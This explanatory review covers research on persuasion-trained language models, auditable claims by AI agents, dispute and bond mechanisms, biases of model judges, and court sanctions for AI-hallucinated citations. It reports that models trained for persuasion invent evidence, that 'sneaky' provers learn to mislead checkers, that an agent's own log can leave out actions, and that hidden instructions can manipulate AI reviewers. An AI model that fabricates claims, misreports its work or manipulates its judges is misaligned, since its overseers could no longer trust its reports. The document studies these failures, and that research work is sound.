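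Later experiments reward persuasion directly, and the loss of accuracy varies widely. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with models that tried to change their minds. An automatic checker assessed over 466,000 of the models' claims and rated 81% as accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

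One method had a model write at least twelve drafts of each reply and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. With two open Llama models, this moved people's opinions by a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, but the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. Because the method selects among drafts without retraining the model that writes them, it shows which replies a reward for persuasion would favor but not what a model would learn from that reward. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and hardly changed persuasion.

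Other changes reduced accuracy far more. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Across the most persuasive combinations of model and method, the models made an average of 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or roughly 6.6 claims. Across all conditions, they averaged 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate, or roughly 0.9.

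The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making more claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use invented information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that inaccurate ones made conversations more persuasive.

A second set of experiments explains why listeners don't correct this. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had models compete against elite debaters and professional canvassers. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12, and its advantage over coached debaters disappeared.

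Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did (R² of 0.89 compared with 0.75, where 1 is perfect). The listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05). Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

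These results matter for long arguments because extra claims make an argument more persuasive but less reliable. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 54% for 12 claims and 15% for 37. A false claim may do limited damage in a political conversation, where most claims are separate reasons, but it can leave the conclusion unsupported when later claims depend on earlier ones. However, the models in these experiments were following instructions to persuade, which an agent writing a report normally doesn't have.

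### Training that rewards winning an audience

In two studies, researchers trained models to persuade other models. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had Qwen and Llama models with 8 billion parameters write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o mini played an audience of twenty characters, who chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou trained each model on the winning versions, and in some runs also on the audience's comments, while instructing it to stay truthful.

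Harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, but often by very little. The share of Qwen's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9% to at most 1.4%, or from about 9 to 15 of 1,024 pitches, which could easily be chance. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8% with one training method, an increase too large to be chance. With the same method, disinformation in Llama's posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

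The link between persuasion and misrepresentation is also weak. With one training method, Qwen's pitches won almost exactly half their contests against the original model's, so any extra misrepresentation didn't help it win. El and Zou tested only one of the trained models, Llama, with people, who preferred its product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. Small Qwen models played the prosecutor in cases from London's historical Old Bailey court, and a larger Qwen model played the juror. The prosecutor had three turns to speak, and its reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of guilt. It worked from a fixed list of evidence, so a judge could look for claims that went beyond the list.

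When a model acting as juror began with a 10% probability of guilt, the smallest model acting as prosecutor raised it to 59% on average before training and to 96% afterwards. The number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also invented more claims in two settings they had not trained on, where the task was to persuade a person, again played by a model, to view a house or change their diet.

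These figures don't show how often a human juror would accept the fabrications. The same large Qwen model played the juror and identified the fabrications, so the kinds it tends to miss affect both measures. Wei and colleagues found that some honest tactics, including logical arguments, were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. But the reward depended only on that belief and didn't distinguish honest tactics from fabrication, and the trained models used much more fabrication.

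Ordinary training for approval can also increase milder forms of misleading language. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that empty rhetoric, technically true but misleading statements, vague wording and unverified claims all became more common after RLHF in a test about products for sale. After the same training, more than 80% of the model's responses got the highest satisfaction rating.

### Training for answers and arguments that hold up

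If the trouble comes from rewarding models for being believed, rewarding them for being correct should reduce it. Wen and colleagues tested this by retraining their models to give the right answer or, for programs, to pass every test in the benchmark. Accuracy improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than under the original rewards. When judging programs, evaluators also became more confident and better calibrated.

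Rewarding a model for its answers doesn't make its reasons any better, though. In the reading task, the retrained model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators marked themselves as unsure. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) also found that rewarding a model only for correct final answers in school mathematics could make its solutions harder to check.

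Their remedy was to train a strong model to write correct solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, would accept. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. To make the verifier harder to fool, the researchers also trained a "sneaky" version of the strong model to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. Training alternated among the three models. The helpful version became more accurate, and people working under time limits became better at judging its solutions.

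The same people became worse at judging the sneaky version's solutions. Kirchner and colleagues therefore provide evidence that training can produce arguments a weaker checker can follow, but that training against a weaker checker can also produce errors that mislead people. Unlike the sneaky version, the helpful model earned its reward only for correct solutions. Researchers could check correctness because school mathematics problems have known answers, whereas a council that wants an argument about its bridge has no known answer to check it against.

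Wei and colleagues tried several remedies in the courtroom game. Individual changes, such as better instructions or a penalty for misleading tactics, helped less than a combination of three: guidance on acceptable tactics, brief training on honest examples and a loss of reward for misleading tactics. With all three, the prosecutor balanced persuasion and honesty about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. This approach requires a judge that can recognize misleading tactics, which was easier here because the evidence list was fixed.

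Rewarding agents for persuasion does not necessarily make the truth harder to identify if someone argues the other side. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) cites earlier work in which training debaters to persuade made a judge better at identifying the true answer. That result depends on an opponent who looks for flaws, and an agent that delivers a report usually has no opponent.

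### Errors, learned errors and deception

These experiments support three different findings, each of which needs its own kind of evidence, although people often describe all the results as models learning to deceive.

| Finding | Evidence needed | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive error: a false claim that people believe | A comparison of people's beliefs with the truth | The political conversations of Hackenburg and colleagues |
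| Learned persuasive error: training makes false claims more convincing | The same comparison before and after training | The reading and programming tasks of Wen and colleagues, with the faults described above |
| Intended deception: the model states something it has identified as false | Evidence of what the model had identified as false | Part of the courtroom experiment of Wei and colleagues |

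When OpenAI monitored its o1 model, its definition of intended deception included "knowingly providing incorrect information to a user", as quoted in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. The experiment by Wen and colleagues doesn't show that kind of deception, because a model that couldn't see the passage lacked the information to recognize most of its wrong answers as wrong. Training can make such a model's errors more persuasive just by rewarding the arguments that succeed.

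A detector that works on one kind of flawed output may also miss another. Wen and colleagues tested a method that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier, researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, and the method detected that code almost perfectly (an AUROC of 99.3%). It did little better than chance at detecting errors made by Wen and colleagues' own programming model.

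Wei and colleagues tested more directly whether the prosecutor knew its invented claims were false, by asking it whether they were true. They asked once outside the game, given the case and evidence, and once during the trial, with an instruction to answer truthfully. The model rejected some of the claims it had made to the juror, and the researchers treated these as deception. It accepted others as true, and they treated these as hallucination, meaning a failure to recognize that the evidence didn't support them.

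As training went on, the model became worse at detecting fabrications, even though they became easier to spot. It also accepted more of them during the trial than outside it. Wei and colleagues suggest that pressure increases hallucination, but a model trained to win the case might also keep defending a claim that it would reject elsewhere. Training the prosecutor to detect fabrications did not reliably make its arguments more honest, so failure to recognize them was probably not the only cause of its dishonest arguments.

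## How a disputed claim is settled

The county council may doubt the agent's claim that engineers designed its bridge for 9,000 vehicles a day. Settling the dispute requires an exact statement of what the agent claimed, a record that could prove either side wrong, and someone to decide who is right.

### What makes a claim disputable

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, considers statements companies make about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao calls a claim auditable if its maker has specified four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy it refers to, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. An auditor must also be able to obtain the records. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it doesn't specify these four things.

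The table applies these conditions to Zhao's email example and to the bridge.

| Condition | Claim about an agent | Claim by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | Every email met policy P-7, version 3 | Engineers designed the bridge for 9,000 vehicles a day |
| Scope | External emails with attachments, 1–31 March 2026 | Weekday traffic in both directions, as planned in 1971 |
| Record that could decide it | Logs of approvals and deliveries | The 1971 design report |
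| Writer other than the claimant | The servers that grant approvals and deliver mail | The bridge's engineers |
| Decision rule | One email without prior approval contradicts the claim | The claim is true if the report gives 8,500 to 9,500 |

A statement can change after it has been approved. Suppose a council officer approves "9,000 vehicles on weekdays", and a later edit drops "on weekdays". The approval still appears beside the statement, but nobody approved the new wording. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permit that covers one exact version and expires once someone has used it to publish. The permit ties the approval to the exact wording, but it does not correct a mistaken approval.

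### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao allows three verdicts. A claim that every email complied with the policy is contradicted if the records establish that one email broke it, and supported if the records cover every email and each one complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

Policy P-7 requires a person to approve the recipient and attachment before the agent sends an email. Zhao invented four emails to show how the verdicts work:

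- For one email, the agent's log, the approval server and the mail gateway all agree. It complied.
- Another went to a press address. The agent's chat window recorded a confirmation, but the approval server's complete log contains no approval. This one email contradicts the claim about the whole month.
- For another, the server's log for that hour is missing. Calling this a violation would be an error, because somebody may have approved the email.
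- The gateway delivered one email that the agent's log doesn't contain. People also use the agent's account, so nobody can tell who sent it.

The last two emails are undecidable.

Zhao also proves that a log kept only by the audited party can never support a claim about every email. In one possible version of March, the agent sent only emails A and B, both with approval. In another, it also sent email C without approval and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so an auditor who reads nothing else must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent C, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

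Signing the log doesn't help, because a signature protects only the entries in the log. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers tampered with an agent's log by omitting or inventing 28 entries. A chain of digital fingerprints over the agent's own log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the agent's software detected all 28.

### From claims about agents to claims by agents

The proof applies directly when an agent makes claims about its own work, such as "I ran every test" or "I searched the archive and found no later survey". The agent's own account can't show that it left nothing out. The council would need the log from the program that ran the tests or the search.

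Most of an agent's claims are about the world, and someone other than the agent usually wrote the evidence for them. That evidence can still be wrong, but Zhao's proofs assume that independent writers record events accurately. The roadside counter was independent of the agent, yet it counted every lorry twice.

The burden of proof also depends on the form of the claim. One good document can support the claim that the report gives 9,000 vehicles. The claim that no survey since 2010 gives a lower figure is more like the claim about every email, since one survey can contradict it but only a complete list of surveys can support it.

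This difference can distort an agent's score. Suppose an agent makes 100 "no survey" claims and 90 are true. If the records are complete enough to support 20 of the true claims, and they contradict 8 of the 10 false ones, only 28 claims have a verdict. The agent would score 71% (20 of 28), even though 90% of its claims are true. A scorer should therefore report how many claims were undecidable and score this kind of claim separately.

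### Publishing arguments that others can contest

Pratt (2026), in *Symposium*, describes a permanent shared record for small groups of researchers who use AI agents. The agents publish data, analyses and arguments to it, and nobody can alter an entry afterwards. An argument consists of assertions, each with a claim and a scope. The author must cite evidence for each assertion, derive it from other assertions or label it an assumption.

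A citation in Symposium can point to a single sentence or table cell, but it can count as evidence only if the publisher has declared that content usable as evidence. The author can also state what result would have been inconsistent with the claim.

Pratt illustrates this with an invented study. An agent argues that a type of lung cancer cell needs the protein MYC to keep growing. It cites the study's data on four cell lines and, separately, the study's sentence generalizing from them, and notes that the two are not independent confirmations. It also states that the claim would have been weaker if one of the four lines had kept growing without MYC, so a critic knows what kind of evidence to look for.

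Another agent can contest the claim by publishing its own argument, and both stay in the record. Software checks that the required fields are filled in, but it doesn't decide who is right. Each author writes a verdict in ordinary prose and says what the verdict is for, because evidence that justifies a cheap experiment may not justify a medical recommendation. This process suits open scientific questions, but it doesn't produce the 1 or 0 that a Brier score needs. To get one, the group would have to add a decision rule and an adjudicator (a person, panel or program that rules on the dispute).

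### Letting a claim stand unless someone challenges it

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose a procedure that ends in a ruling. The three authors work at Google DeepMind, and their proposal concerns tasks that a client gives to an agent:

1. The agent deposits a stake before it starts work.
2. The work counts as successful unless the client challenges it within a set period and deposits a matching bond.
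3. A program tries to resolve the dispute.
4. If it can't, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides, and the contract releases or confiscates the deposits.
5. If someone discovers an error after the period has ended, the agent's reputation still suffers.

The same procedure could work for claims if any reader were allowed to challenge them. It saves effort because only challenged claims need a ruling. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that a client could report false failures to damage an agent's reputation, and that an agent could hide instructions in its work to manipulate an AI reviewer.

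None of these designs has evidence from everyday use:

| Design | What exists | What its authors haven't tested |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao's auditable claims | Definitions, proofs and an invented case | Whether auditors reach the right verdicts |
| Permits for exact versions (Tiltack and colleagues) | Machine-readable rules, formal models and some software tests | Whether it works for real publishers |
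| Symposium (Pratt) | Working software and an invented record | Whether research groups benefit from it |
| Stake and bond (Tomašev and colleagues) | A written proposal | The whole dispute procedure |

### When a challenge pays

Suppose the winner of a dispute takes the loser's deposit. The agent has staked s, the challenger must post a bond b, and checking the claim costs the challenger k. If the challenger wins with probability w, the expected gain is

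ws − (1 − w)b − k

A challenge pays when this is positive, which means

w > (b + k)/(s + b)

With a stake of 10, a bond of 10 and a checking cost of 2, the threshold for disputing a claim is a 12/20, or 60%, chance that it is false. A reader who thinks the chance is 50% will not dispute it.

| Stake | Bond | Checking cost | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 60% |
| 100 | 100 | 2 | 51% |
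| 40 | 10 | 2 | 24% |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 20% |

When the bond equals the stake, challenging a claim is worthwhile only if its probability of being false exceeds ½ + k/(2s), which is never below 50%. Larger deposits therefore can't make it worthwhile to challenge a claim that has a 40% chance of being false. Setting the bond below the stake can, but it also encourages challenges to claims that are probably true.

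An unreliable panel further discourages challenges. If the panel rules correctly 80% of the time, a challenger who needs a 60% chance of winning must be 67% sure that the claim is false (0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.2 = 0.6).

Some challengers have more to gain than the stake. If the council would save another 10 by avoiding a bad decision about the bridge, its threshold falls from 60% to 12/30, or 40%.

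The council can also check the claim before it posts a bond. Suppose the check reveals the truth and the panel always rules correctly. If each check costs 2 and the council wins the stake of 10 when the claim is false, checking makes a profit on average when the chance that the claim is false is above 20%. If 15% of an agent's claims are false, checking them all is profitable only when the stake is above 2/0.15, or about 13.

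### What disputed claims reveal about an agent

Challengers choose claims they expect to be false, so disputed claims are a misleading sample of an agent's work. Suppose an agent makes 100 claims at 90% confidence and 85 are true. Challengers dispute 20, of which 8 are true. The agent is slightly overconfident, but a scorer who looks only at the disputed claims concludes that it is right 40% of the time. The agent's Brier score is 0.49 on the disputed claims and 0.13 on all 100.

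The challengers in this example just break even, because they win 120 (12 × 10), lose 80 (8 × 10) and spend 40 (20 × 2) on checking. If every challenger needs a 60% chance of winning and judges it correctly, at most about 40% of disputed claims will be true, however good the agent is. Accuracy on disputed claims therefore mainly reflects the cost of challenging. An agent that is right 99% of the time would score just as low, although it would face fewer challenges.

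Counting every unchallenged claim as true gives 88% in this example, which is close to the real 85%. But that result depends on how diligently challengers check the claims. If nobody challenged anything, the agent would appear to be right every time.

Random audits repair the bias. Once the challenge period has ended, the scorer picks 20 of the 80 unchallenged claims at random and has someone settle them. Each audited claim then counts four times, because it stands for four unchallenged ones:

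estimated accuracy = (8 + 80 × share of audited claims that are true) / 100

Of the 80 unchallenged claims, 77 are true, so the estimate is 85% on average. If the audit finds one false claim among the 20 claims checked, the estimate is 84%. The standard error is about 3 percentage points, compared with about 7 if the scorer ignored the disputes and audited 20 of all 100 claims. The same weights correct the Brier score.

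The agent must not be able to predict which claims the scorer will audit, or it could take more care with those. Every unchallenged claim also needs some chance of being audited. If the scorer skips claims that take a lot of work to check, the estimate won't cover them.

### Language models as adjudicators

A language model can rule on thousands of disputes cheaply, but irrelevant features of the text can influence its verdict. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, asked models which of two answers was better, then asked again after adding padding, a fake citation, an emotional tone or another irrelevant cue. They tested seven language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and eight decision models, a newer type that gives a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text.

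The decision models were biased in three to eight of twelve tests. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Even models with well-calibrated probabilities could be biased. The language models of 2026 were less biased, and they rarely changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

When a model judges answers, length can count for or against them. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three models, including a Llama model, favored longer answers even when the extra text was filler. GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude slightly preferred shorter answers. All of the models usually chose the longer answer when it was more complete. Because models differ in this way, anyone who appoints one as adjudicator has to test that particular model.

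A confident tone may also help an answer win. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which model judges penalized expressions of uncertainty. With such a judge, an agent that honestly writes "60% sure" could lose to one that overstates its confidence.

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims paired with real and fabricated citations. Both kinds of citation consistently raised the models' hallucination rate. The largest increase, 3 to 22 percentage points, occurred when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim. Legal claims were less affected, and the prestige of the cited journal made little difference. The benchmark didn't test formal disputes, so it doesn't show how often a fake citation would win one.

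Labels also influence model judges. *The Silent Judge* (2025) told judges that one answer dated from 2025 and the other from 1950, then swapped the labels. On LitBench, a set of creative-writing comparisons, the swap shifted GPT-4o's choices by 16 percentage points toward the newer label and Gemini's by 4. Judges also preferred answers labeled as written by a person to those labeled as written by a language model, and GPT-4o's bias was strongest for the label "expert".

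An adjudicator that can inspect the evidence itself can still be misled by someone else's false assessment. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune*, a model with access to a database had to judge whether an agent had moved all 200 rows correctly. It confirmed that all 200 were there. When the prompt included a false assessment from an "expert", the model confirmed the 200 rows again but followed the assessment and ruled that the agent had failed.

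A side can lose a dispute even when its opponent isn't a skilled manipulator. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted their judgments about as much, on average, as deliberate persuasion did.

No record can settle a dispute that depends on values, such as whether the council should replace its bridge. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) varied the systems of logic and ethics that they instructed a model adjudicator to apply. The choice determined the overall direction in which the competing agents' beliefs moved. For such claims, the decision rule that both sides agree on beforehand has to include the values.

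### When a panel helps

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority of them is right 90% of the time. Now suppose that each is still right 80% of the time, but in 10% of disputes they all make the same mistake. The majority is then right 87% of the time, and adding judges cannot raise that above 90%.

Real panels of language models share many more errors than this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The formula that earlier reduced 100 clustered claims to the equivalent of 21 gives the number of independent votes:

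9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single model on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of them. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. The models might share fewer errors on clearer disputes.

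Other studies find that judges make the same errors. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when they were unanimous. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a decision model was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer.

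Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small Qwen model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

A panel is still useful when nobody knows which judge is best. Kohli cites earlier work in which panels of small models outperformed a single large judge, and notes that a panel naturally does better than its average member. The council would probably gain more by adding a different kind of judge, such as an archivist who can open the 1971 report. The archivist may make mistakes, but is less likely to make the same ones as a language model.

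### Appeals and corrections

An appeal to an equally good judge doesn't improve accuracy if every loser appeals. Suppose the original judge gets 80 of 100 rulings right, and an independent second judge who is also right 80% of the time rehears them all. The second judge corrects 16 of the 20 wrong rulings but overturns 16 of the 80 right ones, so 80 rulings are still right.

Appeals help when the people who make them usually have a good case. If 90% of wrong rulings lead to an appeal but only 20% of right ones do, the second judge corrects about 14 wrong rulings and overturns about 3 right ones, raising accuracy to 91%. A fee refunded to the winner could discourage weak appeals. The gain is smaller if the second judge repeats the first judge's mistakes, as another language model might.

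Someone who appeals needs to know how the ruling was reached. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes that the record of a decision should let a reader explain it, see its limits, derive it again and challenge it. If part of the decision can't be derived again, the record should give the reason. For the bridge, the record would include the page of the design report, the accepted range of figures and the route of appeal, and would state that the ruling doesn't cover today's traffic.

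Existing records often omit why a matter was in doubt, what the decision depends on, whether anyone can derive it again and how to challenge it. Brandes examined 25 explanations that online platforms had filed in a European Union database after restricting content or accounts. The database has no fields for these details, and only 2 of the 25 platforms addressed any of them in the free text.

Software can check that a record is complete in form, but Brandes stresses that a false record passes every such check. This matters when models judge disputes. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that their written reasons rarely mention the date labels that influenced their decisions, so someone who reads only those reasons won't find the bias. A better test on appeal is to remove the labels and names and judge the dispute again.

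When an appeal succeeds, the scorer should change the outcome in the agent's record but not the stated confidence. Suppose an agent made a claim with 90% confidence and the original ruling found it false, giving a Brier penalty of 0.81. If the appeal finds the claim true, the penalty becomes 0.01. The new ruling replaces the old one in the score, because counting both would score the same claim twice. If the appeal finds the claim undecidable, the claim no longer has an outcome to score.

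An agent should not be able to erase a claim by withdrawing it. If the agent with 85 true claims out of 100 could delete the 12 false ones that challengers found, its apparent accuracy would rise to 97%. Symposium keeps the original entry and adds a correction, which includes a reference to the entry it replaces and the reason for the change.

An agent that corrects itself should still score better than one that doesn't, so the scorer can average the Brier penalty over time. Suppose an agent gives a false claim 90% confidence for the first 30 days of a 100-day period, then finds its mistake and lowers its confidence to 5% for the other 70. Its average penalty is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.0025 = 0.245, compared with 0.81 if it had never corrected itself.

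Correcting a claim can also affect other claims that rest on it. In Symposium, citations point only to earlier entries, so finding the arguments that depend on a withdrawn claim requires searching for its name. Each of those arguments then needs its own ruling, because its conclusion may still be true for another reason.

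## How courts, conferences and platforms rule on AI-written citations

Courts, scientific conferences and social media platforms already rule on claims written by language models. They don't use the proposed procedures' deposits and bonds, but they still have to decide who looks for faults, who must prove them, what counts as a fault and who bears the cost.

### A brief with fourteen invented cases

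In June 2025, the lawyer Steven Feldman asked a federal court in New York to dismiss a trademark suit that the toy company Flycatcher had brought against his client, Affable Avenue. Two days later Joel MacMull, who represented another company in the same suit, emailed him a list of errors. At least 13 of the cases Feldman cited did not exist, and 8 real ones did not contain the words he had quoted from them. Feldman promised corrections but did not tell the court, so MacMull reported the errors himself.

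District Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered Feldman to show cause, meaning to explain why she should not punish him, according to her February 2026 opinion in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*. His written answer contained another false quotation, and before the hearing he filed a further brief that cited another nonexistent case. Under oath, he said he had found cases through Google, run the first brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. He blamed an automated citation checker for the errors. Failla found that account incoherent and concluded that Feldman's use of AI had produced the nonexistent cases, 14 of the 60 in the brief.

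Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a brief in a US federal court certifies that its legal arguments follow a reasonable inquiry. An appeals court held in 2024 that this means at least reading the cases. But Failla could punish a lawyer on her own initiative only if she also found bad faith. It was enough that Feldman knew his way of using AI was very likely to produce false citations and avoided finding out whether it had, even without proof that he knew the cases were fake. Like the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, she did not treat using AI as an offense in itself.

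Failla entered a default judgment, so Affable lost the case without a ruling on its defense. She chose this extreme penalty largely because Feldman had kept filing false citations after her warnings. US law holds clients to what their lawyers do. Affable's remedy now is presumably to sue its lawyer for malpractice, according to *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

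In October 2026, Failla ordered Feldman to pay MacMull $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to the National Law Review (2026). MacMull had asked for $43,086.59, but Failla cut the fees by 10%, mainly because Feldman practices alone and has limited means. The $4,209 cut implies requested fees of $42,090, or about 73 hours at the approved rate of $575. The National Law Review suggests that such awards may give lawyers a financial incentive to police one another's filings. That incentive looks weak, because MacMull recovered less than he asked for, more than 15 months after his first email, and only after the judge had found bad faith.

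An opposing lawyer may also fail to catch false citations. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that Judge Sharion Aycock in Mississippi sanctioned lawyers on both sides of one case for AI-assisted briefs that cited nonexistent cases.

### Invented, misprinted or misdescribed

In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, another New York case, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein had to decide which of a lawyer's faulty citations counted as fabricated. His distinctions appear in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*:

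| Fault | Fabricated? |
|---|---|
| A real case that supports the point, with the wrong volume or page | No |
| A correct citation with the wrong case name | No |
| A real case on the same topic, with its holding completely misdescribed | No |
| A case that nobody can find by name | Yes |
| A case that isn't where the lawyer said it was and has nothing to do with the point | Yes |

Gorenstein called the misdescribed cases grossly misleading and perhaps deserving of sanctions, but he left them out. That made his task much easier, because a search can settle whether a case exists, but deciding what it held means reading the opinion, and two competent lawyers may read it differently.

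The lawyer, Tricia Lindsay, never explained where the citations came from. Gorenstein reasoned that either a person had deliberately invented them or an AI system had. Since Lindsay denied having any human help, he concluded that it was AI and ordered her to pay $2,500. She had suggested that an established legal research service might have produced the citations, but he saw no evidence that any such service produces invented ones. A 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that these services hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, though a hallucination isn't necessarily an invented case.

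Other judges have punished lawyers for misdescribing their sources. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, also ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500, for a brief with quotations, citations and assertions that the case law did not support. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a lawyer whose AI-drafted brief misstated what cases had held got only a public reprimand, because he had already suffered professionally. A Louisiana judge found seven quotations that were missing from the cited rulings or misrepresented them. The Straits Times reports that he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. Lindsay and the Fifth Circuit lawyer paid the same amount for different faults, and both had been evasive when the judges asked for an explanation. Candor and repetition seem to affect the penalty at least as much as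 the kind of fault.

Misdescription is also easier to miss. In one case in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the court found that eight authorities in a motion did not support the point made, came from the wrong jurisdiction or were quoted inaccurately. It then waited to see how the opposing lawyers would respond. They flagged one nonexistent quotation.

### A count of the cases that courts caught

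Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of these decisions. It listed 1,352 cases in April 2026. By 12 October it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). The database grew by about five cases a day, though some additions may be older decisions.

*AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions at Charlotin's discretion. It also depends on people sending cases in, so its count is not an error rate. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 briefs with invented cases each year. If courts catch 10% of them, the list grows by 1,000, and if they catch 20%, it grows by 2,000, even though lawyers made the same number of errors. Calculating a rate would also require the number of briefs that lawyers wrote with AI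 and got right.

### Over 100 accepted papers rejected

The Association for Computational Linguistics runs a leading conference on language processing. In 2026 its program chairs rejected over 100 papers they had already accepted, because the papers cited works that do not exist. Software flagged suspect references in the final versions, and senior organizers then confirmed by hand that the works did not exist (ACL, 2026). The manual check matters because automatic checks can raise many false alarms.

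The chairs applied a stricter standard than Failla did. Their policy treats an invented reference the same whoever wrote it, so they didn't have to find bad faith or even establish that a language model was involved. Their main reasons were that a fabricated citation compromises the integrity of the whole document and that "ghost references" spread when later authors copy them.

One objection to the rule is that it treats all invented references alike, even though one bad reference need not undermine a result. An invented paper in a list of background reading doesn't affect the experiment, but if it is the source of a number that the results are compared with, that comparison is worthless. The rule is also harder on papers with long bibliographies. If each reference has an independent 0.1% chance of being invented, a paper with 30 references has about a 3% chance of containing at least one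 invented reference, and a paper with 100 has about a 10% chance.

The objection does not apply to the second ground, because a ghost reference misleads later readers even if its role is minor. But deleting the reference before publication would have prevented that too. Rejection makes more sense as a deterrent and as a response to doubts about the paper's other citations. The authors cannot have opened a source that does not exist, so they may not have opened others. ACL's executive later decided that the rejected papers must go through the normal resubmission process, so the work can still be published after another review.

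ACL also holds authors responsible for the relevance of every source they cite. The check that led to these rejections covered only whether the sources exist, so a real paper that contradicts the authors' claim would have passed.

### Notes that need agreement from both sides

Community Notes is a system on the social network X in which volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's work. X shows a note to everyone only if enough contributors from what it calls "different points of view" rate the note helpful. Since September 2025, outside developers have also been able to run AI systems that write notes, but people still do the rating.

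Raters mark a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). In simplified form, the software predicts the rating that rater u gives note n as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

where μ is the average rating and iᵤ is how generous the rater usually is. The product fᵤ × fₙ is the part of the rating that comes from a shared or opposed viewpoint. The software learns these positions from past ratings, and in practice fᵤ is negative for left-leaning raters and positive for right-leaning ones. What remains, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness score, and X shows the note if the score passes a threshold.

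Suppose μ is 0.5, every rater is equally generous, and fᵤ is −1 on the left and 1 on the right. Ninety left-leaning and ten right-leaning people rate two notes:

| | Average on the left | Average on the right | Average of all 100 | iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Note B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

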